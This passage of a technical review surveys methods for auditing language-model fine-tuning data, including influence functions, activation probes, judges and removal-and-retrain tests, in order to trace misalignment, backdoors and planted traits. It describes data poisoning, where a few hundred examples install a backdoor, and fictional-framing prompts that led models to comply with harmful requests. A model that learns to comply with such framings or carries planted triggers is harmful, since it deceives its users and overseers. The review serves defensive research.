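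Both methods can therefore find a small group with a large effect. The test also shows that a modest difference in LDS matters little for finding such groups. LoRIF had a higher LDS than LoGRA, but with only ten queries, the difference between their results at 128 blocks was well within the margin of error.

The highest-ranked examples can still be a poor guide for a person reading them. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and scored about 86,600 instruction examples. They then measured how well the gradients of a few selected examples could be combined to reproduce the gradient of a query. The usual ways of selecting from a ranking often did worse than random selection. They attribute this to a pattern reported in earlier work, where the highest-ranked examples tend to be outliers that score highly for many queries, or near-repeats of one another.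 Their measure penalizes repetition, which makes sense for an explanation but not for an audit, because an auditor who finds one planted example wants to see the rest.

Of these tests, the one that removed 128 blocks is closest to what an auditor needs, but it used ordinary Wikipedia passages as queries and included no planted group. It also can't show whether removing a different set of 128 blocks, each with a low individual score, would have had a larger effect.

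## Activation probes and language-model judges as cheaper auditors

Influence scores estimate how a model would change if an example were removed from its training data. Scoring the content of each example is simpler and often takes less compute. An auditor can do this with a probe, a direction in a model's internal activations that represents a trait or behaviour, by measuring how far the example's activations point in that direction. The auditor can also use a language model as a judge to rate each example against written criteria.

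Besides saving compute, another reason to try this is that gradients often match on surface features. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that the similarity between two examples' gradients depends mainly on the format of the answers, not the content of the task. In *Concept Influence* (FAR.AI and EleutherAI, 2026), for example, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues traced an answer that encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. When they traced the model's "evil" direction instead, the top groups of examples concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

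### Building a trait direction

The usual method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A language model writes pairs of opposite system prompts, such as one asking for flattery and one asking for candour. The model under study answers the same questions with each prompt, and a judge rates the answers. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows this method with five versions of each prompt and 20 questions. It keeps only the answers that the judge scores at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence.

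The next step is to average the activations over the tokens of each answer at one layer of the model. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) defines the trait direction as the mean difference

$$v=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left(P_i-N_i\right)$$

where $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the activations for the $i$-th pair of answers, with and without the trait, and $S$ is the set of pairs that passed the judge. The subtraction cancels what the two answers share, such as their topic. It doesn't cancel anything else that consistently differs between them, so if the flattering answers are also longer, the direction will partly stand for length.

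Building a direction takes little work once the prompts exist, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) made them for 240 traits. Researchers choose the layer partly by trial and error. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through the model, while *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28.

### Scoring an example against it

The simplest score is the dot product $v^{\top}a(x,y)$ of the direction $v$ with the average activation $a(x,y)$ of the training answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Kowal and colleagues call this the Vector Filter. Its weakness is that an answer can score highly even if the model would have written much the same thing anyway.

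*Persona Vectors* therefore uses the projection difference, which subtracts the score of the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt:

$$v^{\top}\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right]$$

Suppose one training answer scores 5 for flattery and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 4.8, while another training answer scores 3 and the model's own scores 0. The dot product ranks the first training answer higher. The projection difference subtracts the model's own score, giving 0.2 for the first and 3 for the second, which is a better guide to what the model has left to learn. But it requires the model to answer every prompt in the dataset.

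Both scores need only the model as it was before fine-tuning, so an auditor can compute them in advance.

### How projections relate to influence

Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is what remains of an influence function after several simplifications. Leaving out the constant $1/n$, the influence of a training example $z$ on a behaviour $\phi$ is

$$-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

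The first method, Concept Influence, replaces the behaviour, normally the loss on a particular output, with the activation of a concept on a test input, $\phi=v^{\top}a(x_{\text{test}})$, where $v$ is the concept's vector. It still uses gradients and curvature, but it leaves out whatever happens after the layer where $v$ was measured. For Qwen2.5-7B, $v$ comes from layer 20 of 28, so changes an example makes to the last eight or so layers don't affect its score.

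The next step uses the chain rule. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table of how much each activation at that layer would respond to a small change in each parameter. It differs from one input to another. The gradient of the concept is then $J_{\text{test}}^{\top}v$. The gradient of the training loss is $J_z^{\top}g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations instead of the parameters. The score becomes

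$$-v^{\top}J_{\text{test}}\,H^{-1}J_z^{\top}g$$

Kowal and colleagues then set the Hessian to the identity matrix, which gives $-v^{\top}J_{\text{test}}J_z^{\top}g$. This ignores how much a parameter change would raise the loss on the other training examples, so an example's score is no higher when its gradient direction is unique than when thousands of other examples share it.

They also replace $J_{\text{test}}J_z^{\top}$ with the identity, which leaves $-v^{\top}g$. The product of the two Jacobians describes how far a parameter change from the training example carries over to the test input. Without it, the test input drops out of the formula, which amounts to assuming that every example's effect transfers equally well. This may be why the projections did worst in Kowal and colleagues' tests when the training data was far from the behaviour in question, as when the data was wrong solutions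 to maths problems and the behaviour was an "evil" persona.

Finally, they replace $-g$, the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more probable, with a rough substitute, the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer. This step is plausible but not derived mathematically, because the gradient depends on how improbable each token of the training answer is under the model, and comparing two finished answers captures that only loosely. The result is the projection difference. Dropping the model's own answer gives the plain dot product.

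The paper writes these formulas without the minus sign. With it, a positive score means that training on the example should strengthen the trait.

The simplifications change the scores substantially. On three of their four datasets, even Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. The dot product and the projection difference agreed more with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the probe-based and gradient-based methods measure different kinds of influence.

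### How much time the shortcuts save

Kowal and colleagues timed the four methods on 1,000 training examples. The last column extends their rates to the 2,152,112 supervised examples in Dolci.

| Method | 1,000 examples | Dolci-Instruct-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 57 seconds | 34 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 85 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 29 days |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 29 days |

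The times for the last two methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. However, the influence functions in this comparison ran slowly, at less than one example per second. LoRIF computed and compressed gradients for about nine examples per second on a model of similar size, and the dot product is only twice as fast, at about 18 per second. The hardware may have differed, but much of the twentyfold advantage probably comes from differences in software.

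### Comparing preference pairs

In a preference pair, the natural comparison for the accepted answer is the rejected answer rather than the model's own answer. Goodfire used this comparison to trace OLMo 2's tendency to comply with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction.

The researchers built the probe from 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO but complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The probe was the mean of these 150 differences. They checked the probe by adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but refused those without one nearly as often as before.

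They represented each training pair the same way, as the activations for the accepted answer minus those for the rejected one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe. The highest-scoring pairs, at about 0.59, mostly rewarded crude or sexual stories about real people or fictional characters and had little to do with false information about competitors. The lowest-scoring pairs, at around −0.6, rewarded refusing similar requests.

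Averaging 150 differences into one probe emphasises what they have in common. The researchers also tried scoring each pair by its highest similarity to any one of the 150. This seems better suited to rare examples, because it can pick out a pair that resembles a single unusual instance of the behaviour.

Scoring all 378,000 pairs with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU and cost \$30. A gradient-based method called LESS took 128 hours and cost \$320, and a language-model judge cost \$500. These figures leave out the search for the 150 prompts, which the probe and LESS needed but the judge did not. The researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests, had both versions of the model answer each one 100 times with and without the formatting instruction, and had GPT-5-mini rate every answer. Those 3.2 million ratings, about four times as many as the judge needed for the whole training set,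 would cost roughly \$2,100 at the same price per answer. A smaller search might have been enough, and an auditor can reuse a probe on other datasets for the same model, but for a single audit the judge may well have been the cheapest of the three.

### Tracing gradients in the activations

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes representation gradient tracing, or RepT, which still uses a gradient but takes it with respect to the activations, like the $g$ in Kowal and colleagues' derivation. RepT gives every training example and every query a signature that joins two vectors end to end. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the request. The second is the gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how the activations would have to change for the model to begin that answer. The score is the cosine similarity between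 the training example's signature and the query's.

The same team had earlier found that influence functions were poor at locating harmful examples. In the new test they fine-tuned three models on 4,750 ordinary instructions and 250 harmful examples, then used harmful answers from the fine-tuned models as queries. The table shows the share of the 250 top-ranked examples that were harmful. A random ranking would score 5%.

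| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 98.8% | 96.6% | 99.2% |
| LESS | 24.0% | 29.2% | 24.3% |
| Influence function | 10.0% | 10.7% | 23.1% |

With 250 backdoored examples instead, RepT scored above 99% on all three models, and no other method exceeded 8%. It also found most of 100 factual errors, such as giving silver's chemical symbol as "Na", that had been planted among 1,000 examples.

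RepT's running time depends little on how many parameters the developer trains. For Llama-2-7B with an adapter, RepT took 22 minutes, LESS took 34 minutes, and influence functions took 20 hours. With full fine-tuning, RepT took 26 minutes and LESS took 140 hours.

These results are impressive, but the task was probably easy for any method that responds to content. The harmful examples all came from one collection of harmful requests, while the rest came from a general instruction dataset. A simple classifier might have separated them just as well, but Li, Zhao and colleagues compared RepT only with gradient-based methods. For the backdoor, the queries contained the same trigger as the planted examples, so an auditor would need to have already seen the backdoor work. The first token of an answer is also an especially good place to look for compliance with harmful requests, because models often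 begin to refuse or comply there. A harmful suggestion in the third paragraph of a helpful answer might be harder to find.

### Judges and classifiers

A language-model judge needs neither gradients nor access to the model under audit. Goodfire's judge scored every accepted and rejected answer from 0 (safe) to 100 (extremely harmful), and the researchers ranked pairs by the difference. Since the behaviour depended on formatting instructions, they also tried a longer rubric that reserved scores near 100 for harmful answers that also obeyed such instructions. This rubric included worked examples, such as a neutral score of 40 for naming the capital of France. The added detail did not significantly change the results.

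Some recent models are built to judge conversations against written rules. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for this task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives a policy and a required output format along with the conversation. DynaGuard, a smaller model, receives a numbered list of rules and answers "PASS" or "FAIL". An auditor can therefore change what either model looks for by editing the policy or rules.

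Content classifiers learn their categories in training. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, trained an open classifier on 86,759 items covering 13 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to misinformation. It separately labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label is needed because if someone asks how to kill a Python process, an answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless. The three labels together could also pick out preference pairs like those Goodfire traced in OLMo 2's data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer classifier that also judges requests and responses separately, with a safety policy and a list of categories in its prompt.

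Harm is partly a matter of opinion, which limits how accurate any of these tools can be. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal but only 0.50 on whether it was harmful.

### What an example says and what it does

A judge's score depends on the text and the rubric, and a probe's score also depends on the model that processes the text. Unlike influence, neither score depends on the other training examples. A judge can therefore give each of 250 near-identical planted examples the same high score it would give a unique one, so masking can't hide the group if its content looks wrong.

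The disadvantage is that an example's content can be a poor predictor of its effect on the model. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice and tested how well two methods distinguished them. Given one random example of each kind, WildGuard rated the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time, while an EK-FAC influence function ranked it higher only 91.7% of the time. Yet removing examples by their EK-FAC scores changed the model's misalignment at least as much as removing them by their WildGuard scores.

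The form of an example matters too. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the web documents that most strongly activated misaligned persona features did not reliably make the models misaligned. Fine-tuning on the same material did when a language model had first turned it into questions and answers. A probe for villainy would flag both versions, though only the question-and-answer version is clearly dangerous. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that two datasets teaching the same false fact had similar projections onto eight persona vectors but misaligned models to different degrees.

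Across a whole preference dataset, however, content can predict the effect of training quite well. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to measure which features were more active in Dolci's accepted answers than in its rejected ones. They then trained a Llama model on the pairs with DPO and checked whether the same features became more active in its answers. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the observed changes for response features across the dataset, and 58% for particular kinds of prompt. The test used prompts from Dolci, which probably helped. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the 58% figure is lower because many of those kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. In Dolci, 0.1% is about 260 pairs, and a group of roughly that size can install a backdoor.

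Some researchers are trying to predict influence from the text itself. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a separate text encoder so that the similarity between its representations of two examples approximates the similarity between their gradients. An auditor could then score new examples without computing their gradients. The scores are limited by the gradient similarities used for training, which come from a single checkpoint and leave out the curvature. An earlier method, AirRep, learns instead from the results of thousands of small training runs. Those results are closer to what an auditor wants to know, but they take far more computation to produce.

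## Tests of audits by removing data and retraining

The most direct test of an audit is to delete the examples it flags, retrain the model and see whether the unwanted behaviour goes away. Researchers need to compare the result with that of deleting the same number of examples at random, because training on less data may itself reduce the behaviour. Researchers have run such tests on planted data, where they know which examples are bad, and on data that developers used to train public models.

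### When every example is bad

Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the trained model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Every example was bad, so they tested whether some did more harm than others. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and trained 12 models per condition. Each model answered each of 44 questions ten times. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 9, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned.

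Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Choosing what to remove with WildGuard, the content classifier, had less effect. Removing the 20% rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the 20% rated least harmful raised the rate to about 47%.

A drop of five points is small, but it would be hard for any ranking to produce a much larger one, because the removal left 4,720 bad examples in the set and about 295 chosen at random are enough to produce the full effect.

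The differences between examples are clearer when a model trains on only a few of them. Training on one selected 5% of the data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with only 20% for a different 5%. Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples by influence, split them into ten equal parts and trained on each part separately. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate 20 points higher than a random tenth, the least influential tenth produced one 20 points lower, and the rate mostly fell from one part to the next as influence decreased. Influence in this dataset is therefore graded, so an auditor would not find a small set of examples that explains the behaviour, or a large remainder that is safe to keep.

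A very small group of examples can still be enough to misalign the model if training repeats it often. When the researchers repeated the top 1% (59 examples) until training was as long as on the full set, the model regained most of its misalignment. The bottom 1%, repeated just as often, barely raised misalignment.

One of the most influential examples advises someone with a three-year career gap to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but not malicious. A language model rated the examples on wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate, and choosing training data by these ratings changed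 misalignment less than choosing it by influence. An example's length and training loss barely predicted its influence. The link with clear wrongness is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI finding that subtle mistakes did slightly more harm than obvious ones.

Influence scores depend on the model as well as the data. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice, and it was sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still helped, but generally less than using OLMo's own. An auditor therefore can't assume that one model's ranking of a dataset holds for another.

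The choice of test questions mattered less. Scores from half of the 44 questions worked about as well as scores from all of them. Scores based on one type of question, such as everyday advice, also predicted misalignment on the other types. An auditor who has seen only some of a model's misbehaviour may still be able to trace the rest, at least when it all has a common cause.

### Mixtures of good and bad examples

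A more realistic audit has to separate bad examples from good ones. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. When the highest-scoring examples were removed, a judge rated the model's answers as substantially less "evil". Training on only the top 10 to 20% often made the model much worse than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

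Concept Influence, which traces a trait direction through gradients and curvature, gave the best results for the "evil" trait on all four datasets. For flattery, the projection difference, which takes less compute, did best on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model already flattered users somewhat before training, and the projection difference subtracts what the model would have written anyway.

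The researchers also removed whole groups of examples, using a sparse autoencoder to group them by shared features. Concept Influence again worked better than ordinary influence functions, but its advantage was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. That may help a developer willing to discard much of a dataset, but it isn't evidence that the method can pick out a small group of examples.

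Before applying their methods to real data, Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

| Ranking | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
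| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.0% |

Removing examples with the judge worked nearly as well as removing them by their true labels. EK-FAC removed many more bad examples than random removal did, but the resulting model was hardly better. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so sampling noise alone could produce a gap of 1.8 points. The activation method removed fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but still halved the rate of misaligned answers. Perhaps the examples it removed were more harmful, as Paulo and colleagues' results would suggest, although differences between training runs could also explain the result.

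EK-FAC's poor result contrasts with Paulo and colleagues' test on an equal mix of good and bad advice, where it did at least as well as WildGuard. The choice of query may partly explain the difference. Paulo and colleagues' query contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones, which cancels out features they share, such as being advice written in English.

This control was still much easier than an audit. Half the data was bad, it all came from one source, and the researchers removed exactly as many examples as there were bad ones.

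Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in a smaller share of a realistic dataset, Dolci. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in its supervised data and replaced 5% of its preference pairs, about 13,000, with pairs in which only the accepted answer showed the trait. One version taught the model to mention goblins, and according to Goodfire, it then brought them up in about half of its answers, in unrelated contexts. Other versions taught cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence or avoidance of conflict.

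They then tried four ways to stop the model from learning the trait. One was to remove the tokens that expressed it. Another, inoculation prompting, added an instruction asking for the trait during training and left it out afterwards, so that the model could attribute the trait to the instruction. The third pushed the model's activations towards the trait during training, which left less for the training itself to change. The last, reward shaping, subtracted a score for the trait from the reward $r$. In theory, the best model under the new reward is

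$$\pi_*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda s_u(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $s_u$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves. If the data rewards the trait by about $\lambda s_u$, the subtraction cancels that reward and leaves the rest intact.

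All four reduced the planted traits, but removing tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as formality and overconfidence. These traits don't depend on particular words that a filter can delete, as mentions of goblins do.

### A harmful behaviour traced in real data

The best evidence from real data is Goodfire's audit of OLMo 2. After DPO, the model began to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. The researchers ranked all 378,000 preference pairs, removed up to 30,000 of the highest-ranked, and repeated DPO from the same starting model. They tested the retrained models on 120 prompts from a public collection of real conversations, none of which had been used for the probe, with 100 answers to each prompt.

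Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing the 30,000 ranked highest by the judge or by LESS, the gradient method. Once built, the probe also took the least compute of the three to run.

However, removing 30,000 pairs took out 8% of the dataset and still left more than a third of the behaviour. At the smallest removal, 3,000 pairs, the judge and LESS both did better than the probe. Small removals matter more to an auditor looking for a small group of pairs. The comparison may also slightly understate LESS's performance, because its gradients came from an adapter trained on a random 5% of the pairs. If that sample included few of the responsible pairs, the adapter may not have learned the behaviour well.

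Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the same 30,000 pairs worked better than deleting them, reducing harmful answers by 78%. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the pairs were mislabelled, but swapping would probably do more than deletion even if the labels were a matter of taste, because it adds up to 30,000 new examples that favour refusing. Training on the swapped data also slightly lowered the model's score on a school maths test. Both deletion and swapping made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests, which is unsurprising because many of the top pairs concern crude comedy rather than anything dangerous.

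Goodfire got the largest reduction, 84%, by dropping every pair with an answer from any of the four language models that seemed most responsible for the behaviour. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset. This method is much blunter, since it would remove about 37% of the pairs if all twenty models had contributed equally. Each ranking method picked a different set of four models. The most effective set came from scoring each pair by its closest match to any single example of the behaviour, rather than to the average. Maths performance did not drop significantly, so a developer with plenty of data might reasonably accept losing that much of it.

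Kowal and colleagues also tested removal on OpenAssistant, a public collection of real conversations written by people, about 2 to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English conversations raised its score on a test of instruction following from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the simple dot product rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Part of that improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data. The evil scores were also all very low, so there wasn't much harm to remove.

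### Faults that Goodfire found in Dolci

Goodfire's work on Dolci shows that a fault can be hard to fix even after researchers find the data responsible. Goodfire trained models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on preference data, mostly Dolci, and used an earlier dataset, Tulu 3, for the largest.

They had the most success with harmful requests framed as fiction. Training on the original pairs raised the models' general performance but made them more likely to answer such requests. In one of the pairs responsible, the prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in an invented world without ethics and find a drug dealer there. The accepted answer complied, while the rejected one refused. After ordinary DPO, a model tried to help when asked to describe an illegal modification that makes a pistol fully automatic, supposedly for a thriller. After DPO on the corrected data, it refused. Goodfire reports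 that general performance rose by about the same amount with either dataset.

The invented links on sensitive topics were harder to remove. Goodfire's interventions reduced their number, but it stayed above the level before DPO. Goodfire expects a full fix to need other measures, such as rewriting some of the answers.

Goodfire also found that the trained models praised users who asked profound-sounding but meaningless questions about physics. Flattery had not increased overall, so an ordinary test would not have detected this behavior, and the interventions did not fully remove it. Goodfire changed the training as well as the data, so these cases do not test removal alone, but they suggest that a developer should plan to write better examples as well as delete bad ones.

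### Behaviours that survived removal

Rosser and Lee expected removal to work on ordinary assistant behaviours too. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which this model trained on 100 billion tokens with a lot of maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They then trained an adapter on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the Dolci Think supervised set.

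They chose seven behaviours that seemed to become more common with fine-tuning:

- using bold type and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the examples with a judge, a probe, activation similarity and EK-FAC, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Refusal was the only behaviour that fell clearly more than after random removal. An apparent success for ethical frameworks came from a training run that had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, and the resulting model scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour too. For presenting both sides, they also used the judge to remove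 examples in successive rounds, but its ranking never beat random removal.

Two further experiments suggest that the rankings weren't the main problem. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, every behaviour except refusal still became more common, though bold type and validating feelings increased less. Coding problems contain little about politics or ethics, so there were no obvious examples to remove. Rosser and Lee also deleted every pair of asterisks marking bold type in the training data, and the retrained model used bold in just as many answers.

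Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusal, but the model began to refuse when the researchers added the quarter of the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal. Removing those examples from training weakened refusal. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either experiment alone that the model learned refusal from particular examples.

### Why removal might fail

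Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that mid-training had already given the model one or more assistant personas. On this view, fine-tuning makes the model adopt such a persona, along with its habits, more consistently. Almost any conversation with an assistant would have this effect, so removing a tenth of the conversations changes little.

They found some support for this by starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", as it often began anyway. This brought the model closer to the fine-tuned model on most behaviours, and closed the gap entirely on some, but did not increase refusal. They also gave the mid-trained model the start of a fine-tuned model's answer, cut off just before the behaviour appeared. For most behaviours, it continued as the fine-tuned model had. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which the model seems to have learned during fine-tuning.

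The results for validating feelings don't fit this explanation well. If fine-tuning taught the behaviour, removal should have worked as it did for refusal, but it didn't. Removal was somewhat more effective when Rosser and Lee started from the pretrained model, before mid-training, especially for validating feelings with 10% of the data removed. That fits the idea that mid-training had taught part of the behaviour. They were still surprised by how little effect removal had, given how rare the relevant wording is in the data.

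Kowal and colleagues had a related problem with OpenAssistant. The base version of Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well, probably because of its mid-training, so the effect of their fine-tuning data would have been hard to measure. They used the older Qwen2 instead. As developers put more assistant-like data into earlier stages of training, an audit of the fine-tuning set alone will probably explain less of what a model does.

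There are two reasons to be cautious about the negative results. The fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3 model and 14.5% for the mid-trained one. The researchers may therefore have measured largely whether the model acted as an assistant at all, which would hide smaller changes in its habits. They also told the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for general signs such as deference and hedging, which don't seem closely related to behaviours involving bold type or Chinese politics. The same instructions did work on the risky financial advice, where the bad answers were easier to recognize.

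In the comments on the post, one reader reported a quick replication in which removing bold type from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of bold. The mid-trained model in this replication already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, so fine-tuning could account for less of the bolding. The reader warned that the test questions may have differed from the original ones. Another commenter pointed out that the post's title could mislead people about filtering pretraining data, which the experiments did not test.

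In *Phantom Transfer*, a planted preference survived even after researchers removed every example that looked suspicious. A researcher who had worked on that paper suspected the same cause in both projects, and suggested in a comment that the features that evoke a persona are spread thinly across the text in ways no reader can interpret. The post's team replied that such data may contain very subtle differences in meaning that a real expert on the subject could notice. If so, a better judge could eventually find the responsible examples, but reading them won't help if the commenter is right.

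In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Supervised data is therefore a sensible place to look for the source of a safety problem, but deleting examples won't necessarily solve it. The team warns against assuming that other models, or future versions of Gemini, work the same way. The team's June 2026 follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, used fine-tuning answers from different models to see which behaviours persisted.

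### A suspicious example without a retraining test

In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues describe a worrying training example that gradient methods found but a search for similar text had missed. They found it by looking for examples in OLMo 3's supervised data that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many different queries. Its prompt is a request for a hostile monologue about LGBTQ+ people, set in a distant future where such speech is acceptable. The answer discusses the safety issues, gives a disclaimer and then provides the monologue.

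The queries that led to this example included a request about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal question about negligence. None of them tried to get around the model's rules. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. They recommend replacing such answers and retesting the model.

This is a plausible lead, and the example resembles the fictional requests that Goodfire found in Dolci's preference pairs. But Li and colleagues did not remove the example and retrain, and it may rank highly only because it is an outlier that scores highly for many unrelated queries. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work on image models in which highly influential examples were often outliers rather than representative data. Some of LoGRA's other top results are clearly unrelated to the query. For a question about group theory,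 its top-ranked training example was a refusal to reveal Wonder Woman's Amazon password. A language model rated 32% of LoGRA's top results on OLMo 3 as completely irrelevant to the query, compared with 18% of LoRIF's.

Irrelevant-looking examples can still be influential, so these percentages aren't conclusive. Removing only the monologue and retraining probably wouldn't be conclusive either, because other examples may teach the same habit. A better test would be to remove every example in which the response adds a disclaimer and then complies with a harmful request, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after random removal.

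### What separates success from failure

The table compares the main retraining results. The Dolci results come from changes to the data or to training.

| Behaviour | Training data | What the researchers removed or changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from bad career advice | 5,900 examples, all bad | top 20% by EK-FAC | 45% to 40%; no change with random removal |
| Misalignment from risky financial advice | 12,000 examples, half bad | top 50% by judge | 18.7% to 0%; 13.9% with random removal |
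| Complying with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction | 378,000 preference pairs | top 8% by probe | 63% reduction |
| Complying with harmful requests framed as fiction | about 260,000 preference pairs | data or training | refusal restored in the reported example |
| Inventing links | about 260,000 preference pairs | data or training | partly reduced |
| Praising nonsense about physics | about 260,000 preference pairs | data or training | not fully removed |
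| Refusing harmful requests | 25,000 examples | top 10% by several methods | fell more than with random removal |
| Six other assistant behaviours | 25,000 examples | top 10% by several methods | generally no better than random removal |

Removal works best when the model would not have had the behaviour without the data under audit. For example, OLMo 2 refused the formatted requests until DPO, and OLMo 3 did not learn to refuse from coding problems. Most of the behaviours that survived removal also appeared when the model trained on unrelated examples. A developer can check for this before running any attribution by fine-tuning the same starting model on a narrow and clearly harmless part of the data. If the behaviour appears, searching the rest of the data for its cause is probably not worthwhile.

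Even when the training data causes the behaviour, an audit has to find nearly all of the examples that teach it for their removal to fix the model. Removing a fifth of the bad career advice did little because the rest taught the same thing. With the financial advice, the judge found 97% of the bad examples and the misalignment disappeared, whereas EK-FAC found 71% and the model hardly improved. A method can therefore rank examples well on average and still fail to repair the model if it misses enough of the bad ones.

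Audits also work better when a reader can recognize the bad examples. Judges and probes did well on risky financial advice and compliance with harmful requests, which are visible in the text. Gradient methods have an advantage in principle when the content looks harmless, and Paulo and colleagues showed that these methods can measure differences that a content classifier misses. So far, those differences have been much more useful for choosing what to train on than for removing a behaviour.

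None of the successes on real data came from removing only a few examples. The smallest removal in the OLMo 2 audit was 3,000 pairs, twelve times the 250 documents that were enough to install a backdoor.

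## Finding a handful of examples when the behaviour is unknown

Goodfire's removal test on OLMo 2 started from a behaviour that the researchers had already seen. Most attribution methods require a known behaviour. The influence formula includes the gradient of a particular behaviour, a probe needs examples of it, and a judge needs a rubric that describes it.

An auditor could instead ask the model a broad set of ordinary questions and trace its answers to the training examples that rank highest. That might reveal a general change in the model's character, but it would miss a backdoor, which stays inactive without its trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token phrases. Conditions that nobody planted, such as the formatting instruction that made OLMo 2 comply with harmful requests, can also be hard to guess.

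### How much an auditor would have to read

Suppose a fine-tuning set of a million examples contains $b$ bad ones, and an auditor reads $k$ examples at random. The chance of seeing at least one bad example is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{b}$$

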